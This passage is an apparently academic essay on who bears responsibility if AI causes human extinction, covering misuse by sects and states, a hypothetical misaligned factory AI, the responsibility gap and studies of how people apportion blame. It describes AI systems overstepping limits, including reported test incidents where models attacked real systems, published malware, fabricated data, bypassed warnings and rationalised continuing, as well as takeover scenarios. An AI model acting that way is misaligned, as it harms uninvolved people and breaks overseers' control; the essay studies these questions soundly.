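2. Did anyone intend the outcome, or did they only foresee it? People who foresaw it may deserve blame even if they did not want it. If nobody foresaw it, one can still ask whether somebody should have.
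3. Did the actors act for humanity, or only for themselves? A sincere belief that one is serving humanity is not enough, since a murderous sect could have it too. The other people affected must have agreed to what the actors did, or given them the authority to do it through a procedure they all share. AI developers could not easily claim such authority at present. OODA Loop's *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* cites a Quinnipiac poll in which only 5% of Americans thought that the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests.
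4. Did a non-human agent plan it? An AI that works out the details of a murder for its user is helping with the user's plan. An AI that decides on the killing in pursuit of its own goals has a plan of its own, and the extinction is then at least partly its deed. Whether it could also deserve blame is a further matter, though List sees no conceptual reason why a sufficiently sophisticated robot could not.

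## Misuse: people who use AI to kill everyone

Misuse looks like the easiest of the three routes to attribute, because somebody wants the deaths from the start. In the sect's case, the members want everyone dead and give an AI system an instruction, the system makes a plan, and the plan leads to the deaths. The members also pass some of the work to outsiders, such as a courier who doesn't know what is in the box.

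The courier and the company that trained the system both helped cause the deaths. But the courier only wanted a day's pay, and that motive explains little beyond the delivery of the box. The sect members' aim explains the instruction, the plan, the delivery and the deaths. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, describes such catastrophes as an agent coupled with a tool, because a technology that could destroy the world does nothing until someone uses it, on purpose or by mistake. Torres counts narrow AI systems as tools, but counts a system with at least human-level intelligence as an agent that makes its own decisions. If the sect's AI is that capable, the sect may not be the only agent involved.

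### An AI that obeys

Even a very capable AI agent can serve as a tool if its goals come from the people using it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work and could dominate humanity if it tried. They count a system as aligned if its goals match those of some group, such as its designers, its users or all of humanity. People who deliberately plan to kill everyone need the system to pursue their goal through the plan's many steps. If its goals differ from theirs, they cannot control it and so cannot carry out the plan, though the system might still kill everyone for its own reasons.

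Catastrophic misuse therefore needs an AI aligned closely enough with its operators to obey them, whatever its makers intended. Making AI more controllable lowers the risk that it takes over but gives murderers more dependable help. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think this trade-off is inescapable, because a system aligned with every being whose interests matter morally would have no outsiders to harm. In practice, though, people can use the same alignment techniques to overwrite a system's goals with their own. Even a partly aligned system may be enough for a single catastrophic act.

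Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument is about risk, but it also applies to attribution. If the sect had asked for a malaria vaccine instead, an obedient system would have worked on the vaccine, and nobody would have died. The factory system, by contrast, would have killed everyone once its owners could no longer switch it off, whatever they had asked for. Where the deaths depend on the operators' aim, as in the sect's case, it makes sense to treat the AI as their instrument and attribute the deaths to them.

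The result of the test changes if the AI already wanted everyone dead before the sect contacted it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, in which a system's goals match a group's current goals, from dynamic alignment, in which they still match after the group changes its mind. An AI that already shared the sect's wish could be statically aligned with it and do exactly what the members asked. But if they repented halfway and told it to stop, it would carry on. The members would still be guilty, because they gave the order and meant it, but the AI would also be an author of the killing.

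At the other extreme, the AI might not plan at all. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's account of existential risk concerns systems that have advanced capabilities, can plan, and understand what power over people would allow. A catastrophe doesn't require a machine with all three, because people can supply the planning and strategic understanding themselves. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges without having any goals, since its makers had chosen the target and worked out how to reach it. A more capable system used in the same way could be much more destructive, perhaps well before anyone builds a machine that plans reliably.

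Who does the planning matters for attribution, even if the people and the machine together form a planning system that is equally dangerous either way. If people do all the planning, the machine is no more a candidate for authorship than a rifle is. But a small group may not be able to do it all without a machine that plans. Killing most of humanity might take only a few decisions, but finding the last islanders and herders would take a great many more. A group that left the planning to the machine would still be responsible, just as someone who hires a killer is responsible without knowing which weapon he will use.

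### Four operators and what they intend

People who cause human extinction may have been trying to do something else. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) lists four goals that dangerous agents might have: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilization, setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. Many have only one of these as their ultimate goal. Whether what they do counts as "omnicide" depends partly on how the word is defined. It could work like "homicide" and cover any killing of all human beings by an agent, intended or not, or it could mean the murder of everyone, which is much narrower.

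The first operator wants everyone dead, including themselves. Torres asks in the 2016 paper who would press a "doomsday button", and argues that anyone who did so to cause extinction would have to be both suicidal, meaning that they don't value their own survival, and omnicidal, meaning that they want every other human dead. Torres calls the combination "true omnicide". It excludes most political terrorists, who want to change the world for people who will live in it. It also seems to be rare, though one such person with a button would be enough to cause extinction. Torres found no notable group that combined the two wishes. Thirty-nine members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves in 1997 because they expected to board a spacecraft, but they left everyone else alone. The Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe environmentalist group, comes close in its stated aims, since it has called for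 the extermination of humanity. Torres thinks that the two teenagers who carried out the Columbine school massacre would have pressed the button, but that is a guess, because people who hate their schoolmates don't necessarily hate everybody.

In this case the operator intended exactly what happened, and "omnicide" fits in either sense. It would not fit if the operator sterilised everyone instead, because that would deliberately cause extinction without killing anyone. In 2010 James Lee took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building after demanding that people stop having babies, and Torres thinks Lee would probably have pressed a button that made everyone infertile.

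The second operator wants to survive but fails to. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 to help set off Armageddon, and killed twelve people. It believed that people with great karma or the cult's protection would survive the coming war. Suppose a group with the same belief uses AI to kill everyone outside its shelter, and then the shelter fails. The group murdered everyone else, but its own members died by accident. The result is "omnicide" because all humans are dead, although the group did not intend human extinction and may even have believed it was saving humanity.

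(A would-be dictator who loses control of the AI is a different case, because the system's own aims then do some of the work.)

The third operator is a state. Torres argues that states are unlikely to cause extinction on purpose, since they generally want to survive and usually fight to defend or expand their territory. But a state that wants to force the world's governments to submit with nuclear missiles has to judge how many it can launch without causing a nuclear winter that kills everyone, and Torres points out that the same question arises for weaponised AI. A government might order an AI-run attack expecting ten million deaths, and the system might carry out its orders faithfully, but the effects could spread until everyone is dead. The government would have intended victory and the ten million deaths but not the rest, though it may have known that they were possible.

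This is omnicide only in a broad sense that includes unintended killing, as homicide includes manslaughter. How much blame the leaders deserve depends on what they knew. If their advisers had put the chance of killing everyone at one in ten, the leaders knowingly risked the lives of people who had no part in the war. If nobody could have foreseen the spread, the leaders are to blame for the attack they ordered, and perhaps for starting something they did not understand.

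The fourth operator wants AI to replace humanity. People in the AI industry have defended views of this kind, though usually without proposing to kill anyone. In *Suicidal Compassion*, a hostile survey of such views, Hendrycks (2026) quotes the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Richard Sutton on the prospect of AI causing human extinction. Sutton said that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK." Larry Page, the former Google chief executive, reportedly argued to Elon Musk that AIs should replace humans. In October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system). The post does not call for killing anybody, but Torres (2026) recounts in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many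 people took it to mean that AI should replace humanity.

Sutton's views are milder when he explains them at length. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking that AI or augmented humans will inevitably succeed us: no organisation gives humanity a unified view of how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He encouraged people to feel positive about this, but also said that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". Holding these views does not amount to planning to kill anyone, though it is hard to see how a change could be both inevitable and voluntary, especially as Sutton added that most people have little influence on what happens.

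Other advocates talk mainly about who should be in charge. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella, who inspired a 2025 symposium, wants an AI so wise that people "would gladly prefer" it to determine the future of life, according to a WIRED report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes people who want new, superior beings to live alongside humans from those who want the new beings to replace them. Torres argues that coexistence would not last, because superior beings would have no reason to keep people who use up resources. That prediction may be right, but people who hope for coexistence still do not intend extinction.

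The fourth operator's intent therefore depends on how they mean the replacement to happen. If they tell an AI to kill everyone so that it can inherit the Earth, that is omnicide, even if their motive is noble. Eight billion people would be dead even if the operator counted AIs as part of humanity, which Sutton told Patel we can choose to do, and so claimed that humanity had survived. If the operator instead hands power to an AI and accepts that it may kill people, the operator is reckless, and the killing is at least partly the AI's deed. If people have fewer children until no people are left, AI replaces humanity without omnicide.

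Hendrycks worries most about the reckless version. He cites an estimate by Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because AI will be morally superior, and another 5% or so because it will be fitter to survive. These are one researcher's estimates of his colleagues' opinions, and being comfortable with an outcome is different from working towards it. Hendrycks also imagines that the public votes to keep humans in charge, and utilitarians then release an AI that can take over because they think human control would mean losing too much future wellbeing. His evidence that people at AI companies would do this is weak, and much of it concerns their links to the effective altruism movement, including whom they lived with or married. Anyone who wants a future full of happy AIs also has to get the AI's goals right first, because a misaligned one might fill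 the universe with something nobody values.

### Murder by a few

The sect, the cult in its shelter and the replacement advocate who orders the killing all look like mass murderers. Humans did the killing, but almost none of the victims had any part in it. Calling the extinction self-inflicted requires connecting the rest of humanity to the killing, and one way to do that starts with the number of people who could have carried it out.

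*Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) describes a hypothetical world of 10 billion people in which 500 have a doomsday button. Suppose each has a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by accident, independently of the others. The chance that nobody presses it in a decade is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so disaster is more than 99% likely. The same arithmetic applies to malice. If each holder has a one-in-a-thousand chance per decade of deciding to kill everyone, the chance that somebody does is about 39% in a decade and over 99% in a century.

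With numbers like these, it hardly matters who presses the button, because someone else probably would have done so sooner or later. A better explanation of the extinction may be that humanity handed out 500 buttons. Humans developed them through science, distributed them through markets and allowed this by law. A man who juggles loaded guns until one goes off and kills him has brought about his own death, whichever gun it was. On this view, humanity is the juggler and the sect is one of the guns.

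The argument works against anyone who thinks the sect is the only cause. But the sect, unlike a gun, has aims. The police in a large city can predict that there will be murders next year, and could perhaps prevent some of them, but each murder will still have a murderer. Bad policing explains why there are so many murders, but it doesn't make them suicides. Nor is a murderer excused because somebody else would have killed the same person.

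The juggler also chose to juggle, but particular companies and governments chose to hand out the buttons, and most of the people who died had no say in it. Humanity as a whole did not make that choice, because it has no common procedure for doing so. The comparison may therefore fit those who distributed the buttons and died along with everyone else, but it does not fit their victims.

Extinction by a murderous sect is self-inflicted in the weak sense that the killers belong to the species they destroy. Some writers have similarly called the Khmer Rouge's killing of other Cambodians "autogenocide", because the killers and most of their victims belonged to the same people. But people who use the word do not mean that the dead Cambodians killed themselves.

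The state comes closer to the juggler because it can act for its citizens, whereas a sect cannot act for humanity. If a freely elected parliament votes for the war, the country has arguably destroyed itself. If most of the world's people lived in countries that had voted for such a war, one could say with some justification that much of humanity had recklessly destroyed itself. People in neutral countries would still be victims of a decision made by others.

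### Developers, governments and the AI

Even if the sect is guilty, others may also be responsible. After sorting dangerous agents by their goals, Torres asks who would be most responsible for a global catastrophe, and draws on Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", which focuses on the powerful organisations that produce the dangers. Torres wants to combine the two approaches. For misuse, that means examining both the people who would use AI to kill everyone and the people who make the means available to them.

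Three developers could all contribute to the deaths but differ in how much blame they deserve. The first keeps its system on its own servers, tests it carefully and monitors its customers, but the sect gets around the safeguards in a way no expert had thought of. This developer may deserve no blame. The second publishes the system's weights, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe as the form of release most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse, because anyone who has the weights can undo the safety training. It deserves some blame if it knew how dangerous its system was. The third knows what the sect wants and sells it the system anyway, which makes it an accomplice to murder. But even the third is not an author of the extinction in the way the sect is, unless it shares the sect's aim.

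The second developer could argue that open weights help independent researchers study safety, and that keeping powerful AI in a few hands creates a risk that those few will misuse it, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge. It could also argue that the sect would have used a rival's open system if this one had not existed. If that is true, the release fails the but-for test, but the developer still took the risk and could not be sure that the rival's system would have worked.

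Legal liability is useful here because it can change what companies do beforehand. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung include clearer liability for AI harms among the measures that could reduce the risks of both takeover and misuse. But companies have little reason to fear liability for extinction itself, since no one would be alive to collect damages. To prevent extinction, liability would have to apply to smaller harms and near misses.

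Governments could also require independent risk assessments before release and oblige companies to know who their customers are, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest. A government that had been warned, had the power to impose these requirements and did nothing resembles a police chief who ignores a report of a planned massacre. It did not commit the murders, but it failed in a duty to protect the victims. Fear of falling behind a rival country may explain the failure, and might reduce the blame if acting alone would have achieved little. Most governments have no leading AI company to regulate, so they deserve less blame.

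The AI might share the blame if it could have refused. We call a hired killer a murderer, even though he is following orders, because he understands what he is doing and could say no. By List's conditions for blame, an AI would be like him only if it could judge the killing to be wrong and act on that judgment. If the sect had divided the work into harmless-looking tasks, the AI would be more like a nurse who gives an injection without knowing that someone has swapped the drug. If its makers had trained it to follow every order, so that no judgment of its own could stop it, they would bear most of the blame for its failure to refuse.

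Developers have reasons to build AI that does not refuse instructions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung ask who would want an assistant that deliberately resists instructions, and they note that some safety researchers aim for corrigibility, meaning that people can correct a system from outside. A murderer could also redirect such a system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that a highly capable AI with the goal of resisting misuse would mostly succeed. But it would have to pursue its own goal against the wishes of the person giving the orders, and if its makers got that goal wrong, it could resist them too.

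## Misalignment: an AI system that kills against its makers' wishes

An AI that can refuse a murderer's orders can also refuse its makers' orders, as the factory system eventually does. Its engineers wanted a diligent manager, but it killed everyone for the sake of output. No person wanted those deaths, so if they have an author, it is the system. That doesn't settle who is to blame, because people can deserve blame for a killing that someone or something else carried out.

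### From training to a plan that kills

A system like this gets its goals from training rather than from instructions written line by line. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes how the programmer of a learning machine changes from a coder, who writes each instruction and can check it, into a creator of software whose behaviour comes from training. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large table of numbers that people cannot read directly, so its makers mostly test its behaviour and infer the rest. Researchers can now partly examine a network's internals, but when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did so in 2026, it found only weak evidence about whether its models' statements matched their internal states.

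If engineers reward an AI system when output rises, the system would earn that reward whether its goal was to do what the owners want, only to raise output, or to get a high reading on the output meter. These goals would lead to different behavior only once the system could raise output, or the reading, by doing something the owners would hate.

There is some evidence that training can go wrong in this way. Anthropic reports that models that learn to earn reward in unintended ways on flawed training tasks can become seriously misaligned in other situations too. In some of the tasks Anthropic used to train its Mythos 5 model, the intended solution was unavailable, and the model sometimes fabricated data or bypassed warnings to try to finish, though this behaviour falls far short of pursuing a lasting goal of its own.

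When the factory system kills people who might interfere, their deaths are a means to its goal. When people starve because it has taken their fields, their deaths are a side effect that it expects but does not need. This difference affects who survives. A system that kills to protect itself has a reason to hunt down anyone who might fight back, even on a remote island, but it could ignore a few hundred harmless herders. A system that kills only as a side effect has no reason to hunt anyone, so it would cause extinction only if it took nearly all the habitable land or ruined the air and water.

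No one has seen an AI system go through all these steps, and the process could stop at any of them. Training might produce the goal the engineers intended, or someone might notice in time that it had not.

### The case that the machine did it

Suppose the owners also told the factory system never to harm anyone. It understood the instruction, predicted the deaths and went ahead anyway. This fits DeepMind's definition of misalignment, and we would call it murder if a person did it. The system's goal, rather than the owners' wishes, explains the deaths. If the owners had blocked one route to more land, the system would have looked for another.

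Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines a military aircraft with a similar degree of independence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has made no targeting error, knows what will happen, and has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow holds that an autonomous agent's actions originate in the agent and reflect its own ends, and that to this extent nobody else can be responsible for them. But an action can be an agent's own even when someone else shares responsibility for it. If a man lends his car to a friend who has threatened to run somebody over, and the friend does it, the friend is the killer, but the lender is also to blame.

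One could object that the factory system acquired its goal in training and never chose it, whereas Sparrow says that a fully autonomous agent has, in some sense, chosen its ends. But people do not choose most of their basic wants either, and we still attribute their crimes to them. The origin of the goal would matter more if the makers had put it there on purpose, because the deaths would then trace back to one of their own aims.

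Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, denies that today's AI systems act at all. He imagines an automated car factory that does nothing until a person presses a button. One day a part is missing, and instead of halting, the robots redesign the car to do without it. In Calderonio's view, the robots have executed a program that allowed for adaptation, without deciding anything. He argues that they could not have declined to start, whereas a person can stay in bed when an alarm clock rings.

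This shows that people are among the causes, but not that the aims of whoever pressed the button explain what followed. Those aims do explain what happens in Calderonio's example, where the robots improvise to finish the car that somebody asked for, whereas the factory system improvises to do something nobody requested. One could still call this executing a program, but no person wrote the part of the program that explains the deaths, or wanted what that part does.

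Even if the machine is the author of the deaths, it may not meet List's conditions for blame, which require moral judgment. The factory system can predict that people will die and that its makers would object, yet treat both facts only as obstacles to plan around. Unlike the deluded man who cut the brake hose, it has the facts right, but it may not understand why they matter morally.

### The case that people failed

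On one view, blaming the machine for the deaths is like a zookeeper blaming a tiger that got out of a badly built cage and killed a visitor. Responsibility lies with the people who built and deployed the system, as it would with those who built and inspected the cage. The engineers chose to reward only output. The company gave the system control of one factory after another without a reliable way to find out what its goals were, although researchers had been warning about such systems for years.

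The zookeeper who says "the tiger did it" is telling the truth, but that isn't an excuse. The makers can be to blame for deaths even when the killing is the machine's deed, much as Rath's mechanic was to blame for a crash that was not his deed.

People have long disagreed about what to call such a catastrophe. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger objects that calling it an accident absolves the people who developed and deployed the technology. He argues that they should have known better, and that some of them almost certainly did. He also rejects "misuse", because almost nobody wants to destroy the world. In his view, most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of catastrophe in return for a large personal benefit.

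Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind paper, replied under Krueger's post that when a product fails, the word "accident" seems to invite blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, and they blame Boeing. Shah thought the word "structural" was the one that suggests nobody in particular was at fault. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident used the word "accident" in its title and assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes also wanted a short way to describe an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who turned it on, because newcomers keep assuming that the danger must come from villains.

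Krueger granted that Shah had a good point, but worried that people who hear "accident" will think developers only need to be more careful and overlook the incentives that make them less careful. He and Byrnes did agree that accident and misuse are a bad pair of categories. Byrnes gave the example of a war in which AIs on both sides do what their generals want, and humanity dies in the crossfire.

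Shah and Byrnes seem right about how people use the word "accident", and Krueger is right that incentives matter. But apart from whether it excuses the makers, calling an AI's killings an accident describes only the makers' mistake and leaves out the AI's intent. If a guard forgets to lock a cell and the prisoner walks out and kills someone, the guard left the door unlocked by accident, but the prisoner still committed murder.

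### What Anthropic put down to people and to its models

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Nobody died, but the company had to divide responsibility between people and machines. It had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected. In the most worrying incident, Mythos 5 published malicious software, which 15 real systems installed. In another, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target.

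Anthropic changed its mind about how to divide the responsibility. In July, it argued in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that the three incidents it then knew of were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they encountered was part of the exercise. By September, it regretted relying on what the models said they believed.

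In the later assessment, Anthropic still calls the configuration error the proximate cause, but it also admits other human failings. Its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 on tasks designed to teach a model to accept failure rather than get round a legitimate obstacle, but it released a version trained without them. Employees found the released version much more usable, and some weak evidence suggested that the tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving the tasks out was a mistake.

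It attributes to the models both biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. When researchers reran the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the attack was allowed. An internal research model stopped once it realised where it was, but it carried on in most reruns.

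Mythos 5 makes it hard to say whether a machine "knows what it is doing". Early in the run, it reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be wrong, then convinced itself that the internet was fake. Avoiding the evidence doesn't excuse a person. Whether the same applies to a model depends on what it means for a model to believe something, and Anthropic says its own researchers sometimes disagreed about such questions.

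Another important difference from the factory story is that Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the task it had given them. They appeared to be pushing past any obstacle to finish that task rather than pursuing plans of their own.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the break-ins to the supply chain for evaluations rather than to four separate models, because one partner had built all four tests. None of the break-ins would have happened if the partner's environment had been sealed off. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The testers had given it internet access on purpose, so a misconfiguration can't explain its behaviour.

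A company can still be responsible for harm when the model it trained is at fault. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, point out that an AI agent's decisions depend on its attitude to risk as well as its goals. For example, one bet on a fair coin might win you 10 or lose you 1, while another might win you 1,000,010 or lose you 1,000,001. Both are worth 4.5 on average, so an agent that cares only about averages has no preference between them, but most people would refuse the second. An AI may take reckless gambles because its designers did a poor job or because they matched its attitude to risk to that of a reckless user. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that its developers may be morally liable for what it does in either case.

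### Negligent or reckless?

A negligent person overlooks a danger they ought to have noticed, while a reckless person notices the danger and takes the risk without a good enough reason. Some AI developers have said publicly that their systems might kill everyone, so in their case there is no need to ask whether they should have known. Leading AI executives signed the 2023 statement about extinction. Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was "very low but not negligible", according to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic called that summer's incidents "valuable warning shots". It added that misalignment in more capable systems could do more extreme harm, and that robustly aligning the extremely powerful models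 of the future is an "unsolved technical challenge".

If a company that had written this then built a system that killed everyone, it could not claim ignorance of the general danger. It might still not have known about the particular flaw that caused the killing, but it could be negligent about that flaw if, for instance, it had skipped a test that would have revealed it. The company could therefore be reckless in building the system at all and negligent in how it built it.

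Stating a danger doesn't by itself make a developer reckless. That depends on whether it had a good enough reason to take the risk. A surgeon who warns that an operation could be fatal is not reckless if the operation is worth the risk and the patient agrees to it. Candour shouldn't count against a developer either, since a rival that had the same evidence and kept quiet would be taking the same risk and also deceiving the public.

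Developers could say that their warnings are mostly about future systems, and that the one they are releasing today may be much safer. That is a reasonable defence of today's release, but it will no longer apply once they build the systems they were warning about. They could also say that the chance of disaster is tiny. But with eight billion people alive, even a chance of one in 100,000 means 80,000 expected deaths, and nearly all of the people at risk, unlike the surgeon's patient, have not agreed to it.

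The most common defence is that a less careful rival would build the system anyway. Competition might lower each company's share of the responsibility, an effect that can be quantified with a formal model of competing developers. It might even justify building the system, if the company really is more careful and its presence makes disaster less likely. Anthropic says it supports a coordinated and verifiable approach to pacing AI development, so it could argue that it is willing to slow down if others do. But a company that relies on this defence has to stay more careful than its rivals, and Anthropic says it gave up some safety with Mythos 5 for a product that people would like better. It says it will not accept this sort of compromise in more powerful models.

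I would call a developer reckless if it believed its next system had a real chance of killing everyone and released it mainly for profit.

A developer would be harder to condemn if it sincerely believed, with good reason, that releasing the system would lower the overall danger, even if that belief turned out to be wrong.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued that nobody is responsible for some of the things learning machines do. He started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. With ordinary products, the instructions pass control from the manufacturer to the user. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible because you knew what candles do, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

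Matthias describes a lift that learns from the traffic in its building. It leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The owner did not tell it to do that, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings since the sale. The error was not a defect in the usual sense either, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible, and he calls this the responsibility gap. He doubts that society will give up such machines, so he expects the gap to widen.

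Sparrow reaches a similar result for the aircraft that bombs the surrendering soldiers, by ruling out the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine. The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But if they disclosed that the machine might attack the wrong targets, they have passed that risk on to the buyer, and the more autonomous the machine is, the less they can control or predict what it does. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer would be responsible for a stray artillery shell, but it seems unfair to punish an officer for a choice the machine made. Sparrow rules out the machine by arguing that only something that can suffer can be punished, and that only something we could punish can be morally responsible.

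Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but do not understand enough to be held responsible for what they do. He concludes that it would be wrong to send these machines to war.

That conclusion limits the gap, because somebody decides to send them. Matthias likewise allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling its lifts without properly advertising the dangers, even if it isn't responsible for the half hour on the 34th floor. The factory system's makers could not have predicted exactly how it would kill people, but if they knew they could not control it and gave it the power stations anyway, they are to blame for that decision. The gap would be complete only if the makers took every reasonable precaution and had no good reason to expect disaster. Developers who have published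 warnings about their own technology will find it hard to claim they had no such reason.

As in the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster, the fault still seems too small for the harm, here because recklessness hardly matches eight billion deaths. If the killing was the machine's own act but the machine cannot deserve blame, there may be no one who deserves as much blame as the deaths seem to call for.

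### Which replies survive an extinction

Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several ways to close the gap, most of them for robots, cars and weapons, but they assume that the world carries on afterwards. Whether a proposal still works when everyone is dead depends on whether it is about holding people responsible or about their being blameworthy. Only the living can hold someone responsible, through trials, compensation and anger, whereas blameworthiness depends on what the person did and knew. If a murderer and his victim were the last two people on Earth, the murderer would still be guilty after his own death.

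The reply that the makers are responsible for building and releasing the system still holds, because it relies only on facts about their conduct, which do not change when the courts disappear.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm proposed in 2018 that we think of people and automated systems as collaborators. In his account, people are the senior partners and bear the responsibility, because they set the goals, supervise the machine and can stop it. This describes the factory well for the years in which the owners could still switch the system off. After that, people no longer supervise the system, so the partnership is over, but the owners would still be to blame for having let their control lapse.

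Calderonio places responsibility on whoever starts the system. In reply to Sparrow, he argues that the officer chose whether to activate the weapon and could foresee that an autonomous weapon might make mistakes. This too is a claim about the past, so it still applies. However, it may blame the wrong person. A technician who knew nothing of the danger could have started the factory system, while the directors who ordered the start and the engineers who had seen the test results knew a great deal. If foresight makes the starter blameworthy, the people who foresaw the most deserve the most blame, regardless of who started the system.

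Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever an autonomous machine does. A general might agree in advance to answer for a robot's crimes, though agreeing to take the blame is different from deserving it. After an extinction, nobody would be left for the general to answer to, but the promise could still have been useful beforehand if it made the general more cautious.

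Finally, one could hold the AI itself accountable. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, there is no owner to hold responsible. A court can seize and sell a ship when its owner is out of reach, and they suggest that courts could similarly seize an AI's funds or stop its software. They set aside whether an AI deserves punishment and consider what arrangement would be useful. Such an arrangement might deter or stop a dangerous system early on, but it needs a court that is stronger than the system, so it would be useless once the factory system had killed the judges.

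### How people divide the blame

Many laypeople seem willing to blame a machine. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave 50 British and American participants a story in which a user tells an AI to make money and the AI hacks bank accounts to do it. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 on average and the user's at 45.

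In a second experiment with about 160 people, Carro and Lagnado varied how much the AI decided for itself. The average blame ratings were as follows.

| Who decided | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose both the goal and the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user chose a harmless goal and the AI chose the hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both, in order to gain influence | 73 | 49 |

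Participants blamed the AI much more when it chose the method, but hardly any more when it also chose the goal. That is surprising if authorship depends on whose aims explain the harm. Perhaps they felt that an AI that turns a harmless request into a crime is already the author of the crime. The experiment did not include a user who wants to kill and leaves the method to the AI, so it provides little evidence about the sect.

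Carro and Lagnado also found that when they added the developer to the story, participants saw the developer as an important cause. They then gave the user a smaller causal role, but not the AI. When a human and an AI swapped roles and did the same things, participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested how people reassign an AI's share of the blame when the law excludes it. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and gave each of them two cases of unintended harm involving generative AI. In one, criminals fake a kidnapping with a cloned voice. The jurors divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the AI, its user and the company that deployed it, and 36% of them blamed the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked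 them to divide it again.

Blame taken away from an AI does not automatically pass to its makers. In these cases, some of it often went to the victim or the user instead of the company. This happened in between 27% and 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, depending on how it is calculated. However, the cases gave jurors something to hold against the victims, such as failing to check whether the kidnapping was real.

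Everyone would be a victim of human extinction. Someone who decides that a machine cannot be at fault, and concludes that humanity must have destroyed itself, shifts the blame onto the victims, as those jurors did, including billions of people who had no part in building the machine.

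## Gradual disempowerment: extinction that nobody decides on

The factory system's goal explained why everyone died, but no such goal explains the deaths in the starving world. The haulage firm wanted to stay in business, the ministries wanted to save money, and the AI systems mostly did what their owners asked. Kulveit and colleagues stress that civilization could drift away from human interests even if every AI system carried out its task as specified, so preventing misalignment of the factory kind would not be enough. Before concluding that such an extinction can be attributed to no one, however, we have to ask whether everyone who made a small contribution is free of blame, and whether the process could kill the last human without somebody deciding that it should.

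### Why institutions look after people

People deliberately steer economies and governments by voting, striking and boycotting companies. Kulveit and colleagues think people have a less visible but more important influence because institutions need them to function. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply a customer's coffee to earn a living, and the customer buys it with money earned from their own work. In the United States, workers' pay makes up about 60% of GDP, a share that has stayed stable for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. An economy that stopped serving people would lose most of its workers and customers.

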